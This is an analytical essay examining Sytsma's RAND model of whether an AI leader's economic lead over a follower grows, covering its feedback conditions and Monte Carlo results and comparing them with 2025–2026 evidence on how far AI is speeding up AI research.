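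A lead can also grow when λx is negative and every gap would close on its own. Suppose hardware is slack. Wider deployment improves the leader's AI at a rate *β*, and better AI widens deployment at a rate *ρ*. The lead grows if this feedback outpaces the closing of both gaps.

The capability gap grows if what it gains from deployment (*β*Δ*z*) is larger than what it loses to diffusion (−λxΔ*x*). This requires a deployment gap that is large relative to the capability gap: Δ*z*/Δ*x* must be above −λx/*β*. The deployment gap grows if *ρ*Δ*x* is larger than −λzΔ*z*, which requires Δ*z*/Δ*x* to be below *ρ*/−λz. Both can grow together only if the lower limit is below the upper one, and this is the case when

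*βρ* > λx · λz.

This is the condition for the deployment flywheel. Sytsma's example sets all three λ terms at −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years, and sets *β* and *ρ* at 0.9. The product on the left is 0.81 and that on the right is 0.04, so the condition holds easily. If the capability and deployment gaps are equal, each loses 0.2 of its size a year through its own λ and gains 0.9 from the other. Both therefore grow at 0.70 a year. (This growth rate and those below are calculations from Sytsma's equations, not figures in the RAND report.)

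Growth at that rate would need hardware to keep up. But with *μ* at 0.1, Sytsma's value for this example, the hardware gap would grow to only about two ninths of the deployment gap, so the throttle would act almost at once.

### Why scarce hardware both slows and entrenches a lead

When hardware binds, better AI no longer leads directly to wider use, because the leader has no machines to run it on. It must first earn more income and spend some of it on hardware. Learning then depends on the hardware gap. With fast capital, the income gap is Δ*x* + Δ*h*, so the equations become

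change in Δ*x* = λx · Δ*x* + *β* · Δ*h*

change in Δ*h* = *μ* · Δ*x* + (λh + *μ*) · Δ*h*.

The same reasoning gives the condition for a hardware reinvestment loop. If λx and λh + *μ* are both negative, the capability gap grows when Δ*h*/Δ*x* is above −λx/*β*, and the hardware gap grows when Δ*h*/Δ*x* is below *μ*/−(λh + *μ*). Both can happen together if

*βμ* > λx(λh + *μ*).

In the flywheel example, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead still grows. When the hardware gap is 0.39 times the capability gap, the capability gap loses 0.2 of its size a year and gains 0.9 × 0.39, or 0.35, so it grows at 0.15 a year. The hardware gap also grows at 0.15, so their ratio stays the same. The lead, measured in logarithms, now doubles in four and a half years instead of one.

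Hardware slows the leader because *μ* has replaced *ρ* in the loop. In Sytsma's ranges, *μ* is at most 0.1, while *ρ* can reach 1.

But the follower needs hardware too, and it has less income to pay for it. It might copy the leader's best model and still be unable to run it as widely. Its developers would then learn less from use, its income would grow more slowly and it would buy fewer machines the next year. Sytsma therefore describes scarce hardware as a moat that protects the leader's position. Whether that protection lasts depends on *μ*. If the leader spends little of its extra income on machines, the hardware gap closes as the follower builds, and the capability gap closes with it.

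In a blog post on the report, Sytsma argues that economic positions could keep diverging even if the best AI models converge, because efficiency gains like those of DeepSeek do not necessarily close gaps in infrastructure. The equations support this less than the post suggests. If capability were level and stayed level, Δ*x* would be 0 and the hardware gap would change only by (λh + *μ*)Δ*h*. With the ranges in the table above, λh + *μ* is never positive, so the hardware gap could not grow. The reinvestment loop works by giving the leader experience that improves its AI. In the cases where it causes divergence, the capability gap widens along with the others. A follower that could match every improvement would break the loop, however many data centres the leader built. (This implication is not in Sytsma's analysis.)

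### Why slow capital changes only the pace

Slow capital reduces the leader's initial income from better AI. When hardware is slack, this does not affect the flywheel, because income is not in the capability or deployment equation. The capability and deployment gaps in the example still grow at 0.70 a year, and the income gap follows later.

When hardware is the binding constraint, slow capital weakens the loop because the leader has less income and so buys fewer machines. If capital depreciates at 10 percent a year, growth in the flywheel example falls from 0.15 to 0.11 a year. The condition for divergence is still the same as with fast capital, because at the threshold between growth and decline the gaps are constant, which gives capital time to catch up fully with income.

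Sytsma derives more complicated stability conditions for this case and says they have no simple interpretation. Within the ranges in the table, however, they reduce to the inequality that applies with fast capital, *βμ* > λx(λh + *μ*), a simplification Sytsma does not make. Slow investment gives a follower more time, but it will not make a widening gap close.

### Four worked examples

Sytsma mentions five illustrative cases, or archetypes, but the table gives parameters for only four. All begin with the same six-month head start, in which *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are each 0.5, and all have fast capital. The growth rates and income ratios below are not Sytsma's. The ratios assume that the head start ends all at once instead of fading, and that the gaps in capability, deployment and hardware are each 0.25 when it ends.

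| Archetype | λx | λz and λh | *β* | *ρ* | *μ* | *τ* | Growth of gap, slack hardware | Growth of gap, binding hardware | Income ratio 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | −0.18 | −0.22 | 1.01 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | +0.13 | −0.02 | 1.4 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | +0.14 | +0.20 | About 1,400 |
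| Deployment flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.70 | +0.15 | Over 1 million |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI progress stalls and the follower catches up. The loops are so weak that the gap shrinks with or without enough hardware. The leader's income is about 65 percent higher than the follower's at the end of the head start and about 6 percent higher ten years later.

In the stable gap archetype, limited hardware keeps the leader's advantage from growing. With unlimited machines, the advantage would grow at 0.13 a year. The throttle makes it shrink instead, but so slowly that the leader is still more than 40 percent richer after 20 years. This case is close to the boundary, since raising both *β* and *μ* by a fifth would make the gap grow, though too slowly to matter much within 20 years.

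In the intelligence explosion archetype, hardware stays slack because the leader reinvests heavily enough to keep its hardware gap larger than its deployment gap. Sytsma produces this case by setting *μ* to 0.15, above the range of 0.003 to 0.1 used in the simulations. The gap grows at 0.14 a year, and the leader reaches a hundredfold income after about 17 years.

The deployment flywheel reaches the same point after about 13 years, without self-improving AI. Sytsma built this archetype to show that divergence does not require an intelligence explosion, and it does. But it also uses values of *β* and *ρ* near the top of their ranges, along with the highest *μ* in the simulations. Hardware becomes the binding constraint soon after the head start, so the result depends on the reinvestment loop, not the flywheel it is named for. In Sytsma's simulations, too, hardware reinvestment produces nearly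 all the hundredfold gaps that arise without an intelligence explosion.

### If catch-up depends on the size of the gap

An income ratio of over a million is as implausible as the infinite output in Davidson's equation. The ratio gets that large because the equations are linear, so a loop that adds 15 percent to a small gap also adds 15 percent to an enormous one. Sytsma notes that if catch-up intensified as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but remain finite.

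How strongly the follower's catch-up responds to distance is an old question in growth economics. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare two rules for a country that learns from a technological leader. Under the exponential rule, the follower's growth from imitation is *c* times the amount by which the leader's productivity exceeds its own, as a fraction of its own. A country half as productive as the leader gains *c* a year, and one a hundredth as productive gains 99 times *c*. Under the logistic rule, distant technologies are also harder to adopt, so the gain never exceeds *c*. Sytsma's rule, in which catch-up is proportional to the gap in logarithms, falls between them. (The comparison with Sytsma's rule is not in either source.)

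| Leader's productivity relative to the follower's | Exponential rule | Sytsma's rule | Logistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0*c* | 0.7*c* | 0.5*c* |
| 10 times | 9*c* | 2.3*c* | 0.9*c* |
| 100 times | 99*c* | 4.6*c* | 0.99*c* |

The choice of rule hardly matters for small gaps but can determine whether a large gap keeps growing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that self-improving AI widens the capability gap by 0.3 times its size each year, while *c* is 0.1. Under Sytsma's rule, the net effect is a λx of 0.2, and the gap grows without limit. Under the exponential rule, the gap stops growing when the leader is about 6.7 times as capable as the follower. Under the logistic rule, the follower's catch-up would reach a maximum while the leader's feedback went on growing, so a follower that could recover from a small gap might be unable to recover from a large one. The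 size of the head start would then affect whether the gap grows or shrinks, which it does not do in Sytsma's model.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two rules on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found that the logistic one fitted the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the productivity growth of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This supports Sytsma's view that diffusion does not always erode a lead. The result is weaker evidence about a rivalry between major powers, because by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold. But the threshold rises with the leader's rate of innovation, so a leader whose AI greatly accelerated its research could leave behind countries that keep up today.

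Sytsma also keeps every coefficient fixed for 20 years, but *β* might rise as better systems learn more from each use, or new bottlenecks might appear as old ones disappear. Diffusion could also be much faster than Sytsma's ranges allow. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, which would halve the gap in six and a half months if the leader stood still. At the lowest λx in Sytsma's simulations, halving it takes more than two years. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Gan measures capability on a different scale and counts the follower's own research separately. Gan's rate also comes from fitting the model to a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and needs a year to catch a leader that stops, rather than from observation.

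## How often the model diverges, and what the numbers mean

No one has measured how much AI developers learn from wider use, or several of the other quantities in Sytsma's equations. Sytsma therefore ran the model 4,000 times with different values, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. About half of the runs ended in a hundredfold gap. That share depends heavily on which values Sytsma allowed, so it is not an estimate of the odds that a real country will gain such a lead.

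### The 4,000 runs

For each 20-year run, a computer drew the uncertain parameters at random from their ranges, with all values in a range equally likely and no parameter depending on another. Sytsma set the other two conditions, which were the length of the leader's head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and whether capital was fast or slow. After the head start, the leader's initial advantages faded exponentially. The published shares and counts imply 500 runs for each of the eight combinations.

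A run counts as convergent if the stability conditions show that a gap would shrink after the head start ends. All other runs diverge, but some diverge too slowly to reach a hundredfold gap by year 20. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Head start | Capital | Converge | Diverge, below hundredfold | Reach a hundredfold gap | Hundredfold, as a share of diverging runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
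| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 | 79.1 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 | 72.2 |

About 20 percent of runs are convergent whatever the head start, because in this model the size of a lead does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. The small differences between rows are about what chance would produce with 500 runs each (this check is not Sytsma's).

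A longer head start makes a growing gap extreme sooner. If a gap grows at 0.2 a year, it doubles in three and a half years, so a leader that begins with twice the gap reaches any given income ratio that much earlier. Extending the head start from 3 months to 24 makes the initial gap roughly eight times as large, which would save the leader about ten of the 20 years. This example is not Sytsma's, and it ignores that the head start fades. Slow capital delays the leader and lowers the hundredfold share by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

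Many of the divergent runs are undramatic. Among those that stay below a hundredfold gap, Sytsma gives the average income ratio at year 20 as only 1.3, so the leader ends up about 30 percent richer than the follower. That figure can't be an ordinary mean, though. Sytsma also reports that lowering the threshold to a fiftyfold gap would add about one percentage point of runs, or some 40 runs. Those 40 alone would lift the mean of the whole group to at least 2.7, even if incomes were equal in all the others. The 1.3 is more likely a median or an average of logarithms. (This check, too, is not Sytsma's.)

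### Which feedback produces the hundredfold gaps

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) include an intelligence explosion. Of the rest, 80 come from the hardware reinvestment loop and 2 from the deployment flywheel.

Sytsma counts a run as an intelligence explosion whenever λx, the rate at which a capability gap feeds itself, is above zero. Sytsma acknowledges that this includes runs where λx is tiny and the other loops cause most of the gap. But the explosion must matter in most of those that reach a hundredfold gap. If runs with an explosion reached that gap only as often as runs without one, about 137 would reach it instead of 1,942 (this comparison is not Sytsma's).

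In a blog post on the report, Sytsma attributes the flywheel's rarity to the very narrow conditions it needs. With plentiful hardware, the feedback between use and improvement is strong enough for divergence in about 86 percent of draws with a negative λx (this calculation is not Sytsma's), but hardware seldom stays plentiful. After the head start, income adds at most a tenth of the income gap to the hardware gap each year, so deployment usually runs ahead of hardware and the reinvestment loop takes over. Sytsma therefore calls the flywheel a plausible entry point into divergence and hardware reinvestment the mechanism that sustains it.

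A hundredfold gap also tends to appear sooner with an intelligence explosion. The median time is about 10 years, and some runs get there in three, compared with a median of about 14.5 years without one. Both medians leave out runs that would have passed the threshold after year 20. Nothing in the equations stops a divergent gap from growing, so all of the runs that diverge, about 79 percent of the total, would eventually reach a hundredfold gap. The share that do so in the simulation therefore depends on how many years Sytsma chose to simulate.

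### How many runs assume an explosion

Sytsma lets λx vary from −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero, which produce an intelligence explosion, make up 62.5 percent of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assume an explosion from the outset. Even the midpoint of the range, 0.10, is the value Sytsma uses in the intelligence explosion archetype.

The assumption about an explosion largely determines the result. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with an explosion reach a hundredfold gap (1,942 of about 2,500), against about 5 percent of the others (82 of about 1,500). Runs with an explosion can't converge in this model, so the roughly 840 convergent runs are all among those without one, and they make up more than half of that group. About 650 of the runs without an explosion diverge, but only one in eight of those reaches a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

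A reader who thinks an explosion more or less likely than 62.5 percent can reweight the two groups:

| Weight given to an intelligence explosion | Resulting share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (implied by Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 78% |

Sytsma did not calculate these figures or the two group rates behind them. They are not probabilities of real events, because the other parameters still come from ranges that nobody chose for their likelihood. The reweighting also keeps Sytsma's mix of weak and strong explosions. In the archetype, a hundredfold gap took about 17 years to develop with a λx of 0.1, even with unusually heavy investment in hardware. Someone who expects a weaker explosion than that should use a figure well below 78 percent for the explosive runs.

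The weight also changes the share of hundredfold gaps that come from runs with an explosion. At a weight of 10 percent, that share is about 61 percent instead of 96 percent. At about 7 percent, it is half.

### Where the upper limit comes from

Sytsma says that the upper end of the λx range has no historical precedent. It combines a fourfold speed-up of AI software, from Eth and Davidson's range of three to six, with two fractions that Sytsma assumed. One is the share of software progress that improves technology in general (one half), and the other is the share of the leader's extra speed that remains after copying (*θ*, one quarter). The upper end is proportional to each fraction.

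Sytsma supports the figure of one half with evidence that better algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of improvements in frontier AI. But that evidence measures the share of AI progress that comes from software, while the calculation depends on the share of software progress that carries over to the rest of the economy, which could be much smaller or larger.

Sytsma offers no evidence for the one quarter, though it matters at least as much. How much of a lead survives copying is the question that divides people who expect convergence from people who expect divergence, so the simulations take part of their answer as given. If *θ* were 0.1, the upper limit would be 0.21, and about 41 percent of draws would include an explosion. If it were 0.5, the limit would be 1.05, and the share would be 78 percent. (These alternatives are not Sytsma's.)

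The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research. That may hold for a year or two, but each run keeps λx fixed for 20 years. Over that time, a λx of 0.5 would multiply the gap in log capability by about 22,000. A follower that automated its own research in year three would gain the same kind of speed-up, and *θ* would have to be low enough to account for that.

Because λx multiplies the gap, while Eth and Davidson's estimates give an amount to add each year, it matters what a corrected version would look like. Suppose the leader gained 0.5 a year whatever the size of the gap. Its technology would still be 100 times as good as the follower's after about nine years, so the correction does not rule out an enormous lead. But the gap would widen at a steady pace, and would stop widening for this reason once the follower had automated its research too. That would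 be a long first-mover advantage, not a lead that feeds on itself. (This alternative is not Sytsma's either.)

The evidence on automated research is disputed. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that experts disagree so much mainly for lack of strong evidence, and that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. Researchers have tried to estimate the returns to research, for example how much more efficient AI software becomes when the number of researchers doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2. High returns would let AIs doing research keep speeding up their own improvement, but with low returns, progress would slow as each advance became harder to find than the last.

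The negative end of the range is based on a longer record. Economists commonly assume that research loses about 15 percent of its value each year, and Sytsma sets the lower limit at twice that rate. This is still an imperfect measure of catching up, because a company's research can become worthless when the same company invents something better, which doesn't help its foreign rivals.

### The ranges with no data

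Even without an explosion, the amount of divergence depends on guesses. Sytsma draws *β*, the strength of learning from use, from 0 to 1 in order to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one. The middle of that range is already a strong effect. If the leader's deployment is 2.7 times the follower's and it has the hardware to match, a *β* of 0.5 improves its relative capability by about 65 percent a year through learning alone. If *β* could not exceed 0.2, the share of explosion-free runs that diverge would fall from almost half to about one in seven when hardware is scarce. (Neither calculation is Sytsma's.)

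Sytsma argues that narrower ranges would give a false impression of precision and might exclude important cases. That is a good reason to explore a wide range, but it doesn't show that a *β* of 0.9 is as likely as one of 0.1, which we would have to assume to read the equally weighted shares as odds.

The simulations also draw each parameter separately, a choice Sytsma is open about, so they combine fast diffusion of capability with slow diffusion of deployment as often as any other pairing. In reality, a leader whose best models leak abroad within weeks would probably also lose its lead in deployment quickly, since foreign firms would have good models to deploy. Drawing the parameters separately makes it possible to see how they interact, but it also makes the number of runs of a given kind a poor guide to how often such a combination would occur.

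### Which findings survive

Sytsma's stated aim in the simulations is to find out which kinds of competition lead to convergence and which to divergence, and to identify patterns that hold across many assumptions. The blog post says the results are not "calibrated forecasts". In the RAND report, Sytsma warns that decisive outcomes are not inevitable and that the model does not predict when AGI will arrive.

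Sytsma also tested some of the choices. Lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of runs that end in a decisive economic advantage by less than one percentage point, and a much wider range for depreciation makes no material difference. Sytsma would also draw the same conclusions if the threshold were an 80-fold or 120-fold gap instead of a hundredfold one.

The result for the threshold follows from the equations. A gap that grows at 0.25 a year takes about eight months to go from a fiftyfold to a hundredfold income ratio (this calculation is not Sytsma's), so few runs end the 20 years between the two. If the follower's catch-up grew stronger as it fell further behind, many gaps might settle at an intermediate size, and the choice of threshold could matter a great deal. None of the checks that Sytsma describes changes the range of λx, which affects the share of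 runs that reach a hundredfold gap far more than capital's share or depreciation does.

Sytsma's claim in the blog post that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" is therefore too strong. It is based on the finding that between 40 and 60 percent of simulations reached a hundredfold gap, but almost all of those simulations assumed an intelligence explosion, which has no precedent. The 82 runs that reached the gap without one are better evidence, but they show only that such an outcome is possible, and they make up about 5 percent of the runs without an explosion.

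The most secure finding is that a lead can grow even though capability, deployment and hardware would each converge on their own. This holds whatever ranges are chosen, as long as they include some values that satisfy the conditions. The roles of the head start and of capital are also secure within the model, because they follow from the equations.

The finding that hardware reinvestment is more prominent than the flywheel is a little less certain. It holds as long as income pays for new hardware slowly compared with how fast deployment grows, which is true across almost all of Sytsma's ranges. Explosions would probably produce extreme gaps sooner than reinvestment does, but the medians of 10 and 14.5 years depend on the ranges and the length of the simulation.

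This criticism means the totals are not evidence about the world. Four fifths of runs diverge, but this doesn't show that divergence is the normal outcome, because five eighths of them had to diverge. The 96 percent figure also doesn't show that a real decisive economic advantage would almost certainly come from an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts that AI research can keep accelerating itself for decades should expect far fewer extreme gaps than Sytsma's totals suggest, and a larger share of them to come from hardware.

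## Which feedbacks can be seen in 2025 and 2026

Since the RAND report appeared, AI companies and outside researchers have published measurements relevant to several of the quantities Sytsma had to guess. Most of them describe a single American company, but Sytsma's equations need differences between two blocs.

### How much AI research AI does

A capability gap can widen itself only if better AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show whether it does. The evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a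 general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates with staff or takes a larger role in more than 90 percent of the work, but does none of it without human involvement.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026. Claude then studied how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to judge how much of the work that product was doing.

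The index also counts tasks and doesn't measure speed. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks but the slowest step is still a person checking the results, research may hardly speed up. An internal Anthropic study from October suggests this is a real problem. In August, the AI agents that employees direct worked six times as many hours as the employees, but agents spend about 80 percent of session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring.

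### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also needs compute for experiments, so making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress by less than four times. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026. Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall research output differ by a factor of ten. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, guesses that a gain of about 3.5 times would be enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and criticises Anthropic's claim that it is about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain Anthropic observed.

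In August 2026, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

METR soon arrived at a higher figure. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training and compute data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. That would mean AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one, though this figure is not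 METR's. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and found that AI mostly helps researchers and does not yet replace them, according to Globaia.

This is the strongest evidence so far that better AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR's benchmark index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

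Estimates from public scores are even less certain. Anthropic tracks its models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6. The difference depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which may have scored so well partly because it was a larger model. Ramez Naam rescaled its result to match the public scores and found a smaller jump. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that he used Claude for the rescaling and that at least one other score in his graph does not match the public figure.

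Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the best score on the index began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was almost two years before Claude led even 1 percent of Anthropic's research. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

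METR's estimate is only half the fourfold speed-up behind Sytsma's upper limit for λx. A doubling would lower that limit from 0.5 to about 0.17, and about 37 percent of the simulations would then assume an intelligence explosion, instead of 62.5 percent. (This calculation is not Sytsma's, and it keeps the assumption that a quarter of the advantage survives copying.)

### When acceleration would sustain itself

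AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop that can sustain the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on the ECI raised research effort by more than about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so 15 percent more effort would eventually add about one more point (15 × 0.065).

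The measured response is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. At 9 percent, each point leads to roughly 0.6 of another point, which leads to roughly a third of a point, so the gains shrink with each round.

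They expect the response to rise as models improve, so this average may understate the current response. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. A 12-fold gain spread over 16 points would be just above the threshold. But the newer model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would be smaller, and these were the most enthusiastic answers.

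Full automation would strengthen the loop, because the research workforce would grow as fast as the software improved. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses existing estimates of the returns to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. Returns above 1 mean progress accelerates. If they stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

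Those estimates are uncertain. In two of the three fields, the plausible range includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so more chips may have made possible some of the gains attributed to better software. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, though their calculation counts compute as well as researchers. With a return of 1, full automation would keep progress at a constant rate.

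Compute may be the tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Chan and colleagues report that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and that it is unclear whether they do. If they do, a country would need a lead in hardware to have an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's model, by contrast, a positive λx widens the capability gap no matter how few chips the leader has.

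The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, but not at most economically valuable work. The leader would then widen its lead on research benchmarks while the income gap barely changed. This cannot happen in Sytsma's equations, because a gain in capability in them multiplies the work of every person and machine.

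### Why faster progress need not widen the gap

All of this concerns how fast AI improves. If Chinese developers' own models speed up their research as much as Claude speeds up Anthropic's, neither China nor the United States gains on the other.

This paragraph and the next adapt the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues to a gap between a leader and a follower, so the results are not theirs. If the leader is five ECI points ahead and both have the same chips and staff, the leader's better models give it about 50 percent more research effort, at 9 percent a point. That advantage can support a lead of about three points, so the other two will fade unless something else sustains them.

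This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If three quarters of the leader's extra discoveries leaked to the follower, as Sytsma assumes for the upper limit of λx, each point would have to raise research effort by about 60 percent before the lead could grow through its own feedback. Between 15 and 60 percent, AI progress could accelerate everywhere without any country's lead growing in this way. The measured 9 percent is below both thresholds, but much further below the 60 percent threshold for divergence.

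### How far behind the follower is

The most common measure of diffusion is the time a follower needs to match what the leader could already do. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but its estimate covered only cyber skills.

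Neither fully measures the gap between the United States and China. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open ones come from elsewhere. Comparisons of public releases also miss models the leader has not released. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. A follower could be four months behind the best model on sale and much further behind the internal model speeding up the leader's research.

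A lag that stays the same does not mean that the capability gap does. Chan and colleagues note that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The table shows what a lag of four months means at each rate and at an invented faster one. (The calculations are not theirs.)

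| Doubling time of task length | Leader's task length relative to the follower's, with a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 1.7 months |
| 1.5 months | 6.3 times | 0.9 months |

When the doubling time fell from seven months to three, the leader's advantage over a follower with a steady four-month lag would have grown from 1.5 times to 2.5 times. To keep the original ratio, the follower would have had to cut its lag by more than half. Measured in logarithms, as in Sytsma's model, the gap would have grown from 0.4 to 0.9.

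The gap between leader and follower can widen without feedback if both sides speed up and the follower copies as quickly as before. A lengthening lag, meaning that the follower takes more time to match the leader, would be better evidence that the lead is reinforcing itself.

A constant gap is ambiguous too. In Sytsma's equations, a permanent head start can balance diffusion. If the follower closes 30 percent of the gap each year and the leader's extra chips and staff add 0.27 a year, the gap stays at 0.9 while the leader keeps that advantage (this example is not Sytsma's). The gap would then look permanent even though λx was clearly negative.

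### The choice of yardstick

The United States and China are almost level on some measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had the highest score, 1,503, and Alibaba was the highest-placed Chinese company listed, with 1,449. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time (this conversion is not in the report). But people who vote on everyday questions may not notice if one model can also finish a task that takes an expert a week.

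*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. It compares developers whose spending on compute keeps growing with developers on a fixed budget, where both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The gap between them eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, but the developer with the growing budget can stay ahead forever on a measure without one, such as the length of task AI can complete.

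Suppose the follower's model answers 98 percent of questions correctly and the leader's answers 99 percent. The scores are one point apart, but the leader's model makes half as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues calculate, using a common rule for how performance grows with scale, that halving the errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. The gap may not matter to a company that checks every answer, but it will matter a great deal to one that wants AI to carry out a thousand steps without supervision.

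Converging benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that countries are converging. The length of tasks a system can handle is closer to what Sytsma's model requires, because it has no maximum score at which differences between systems disappear. But nobody has shown that doubling this length doubles a national economy's productivity.

### Whether wider use improves AI

The deployment flywheel depends on wider use, and people are paying more for AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

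So far the effect on firms' output seems small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that finds chatbots are worth far more to users than AI companies earn from them, so part of the benefit may go to consumers.

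A good test of learning from use would compare developers with similar compute but different amounts of user data. Without such a test, Sytsma's *β* remains a guess. The indirect evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is progress in data, which would favour whoever has the most users. But Chan and colleagues note that recent gains in mathematics and coding came from models that generated their own attempts and learned from automatic checks, which doesn't require users. Wide deployment might matter more in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and expensive.

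The most helpful users may be the developers themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do AI research. A country could benefit from what its AI companies learn this way even if few of its other firms used AI, so surveys of national adoption would not measure it.

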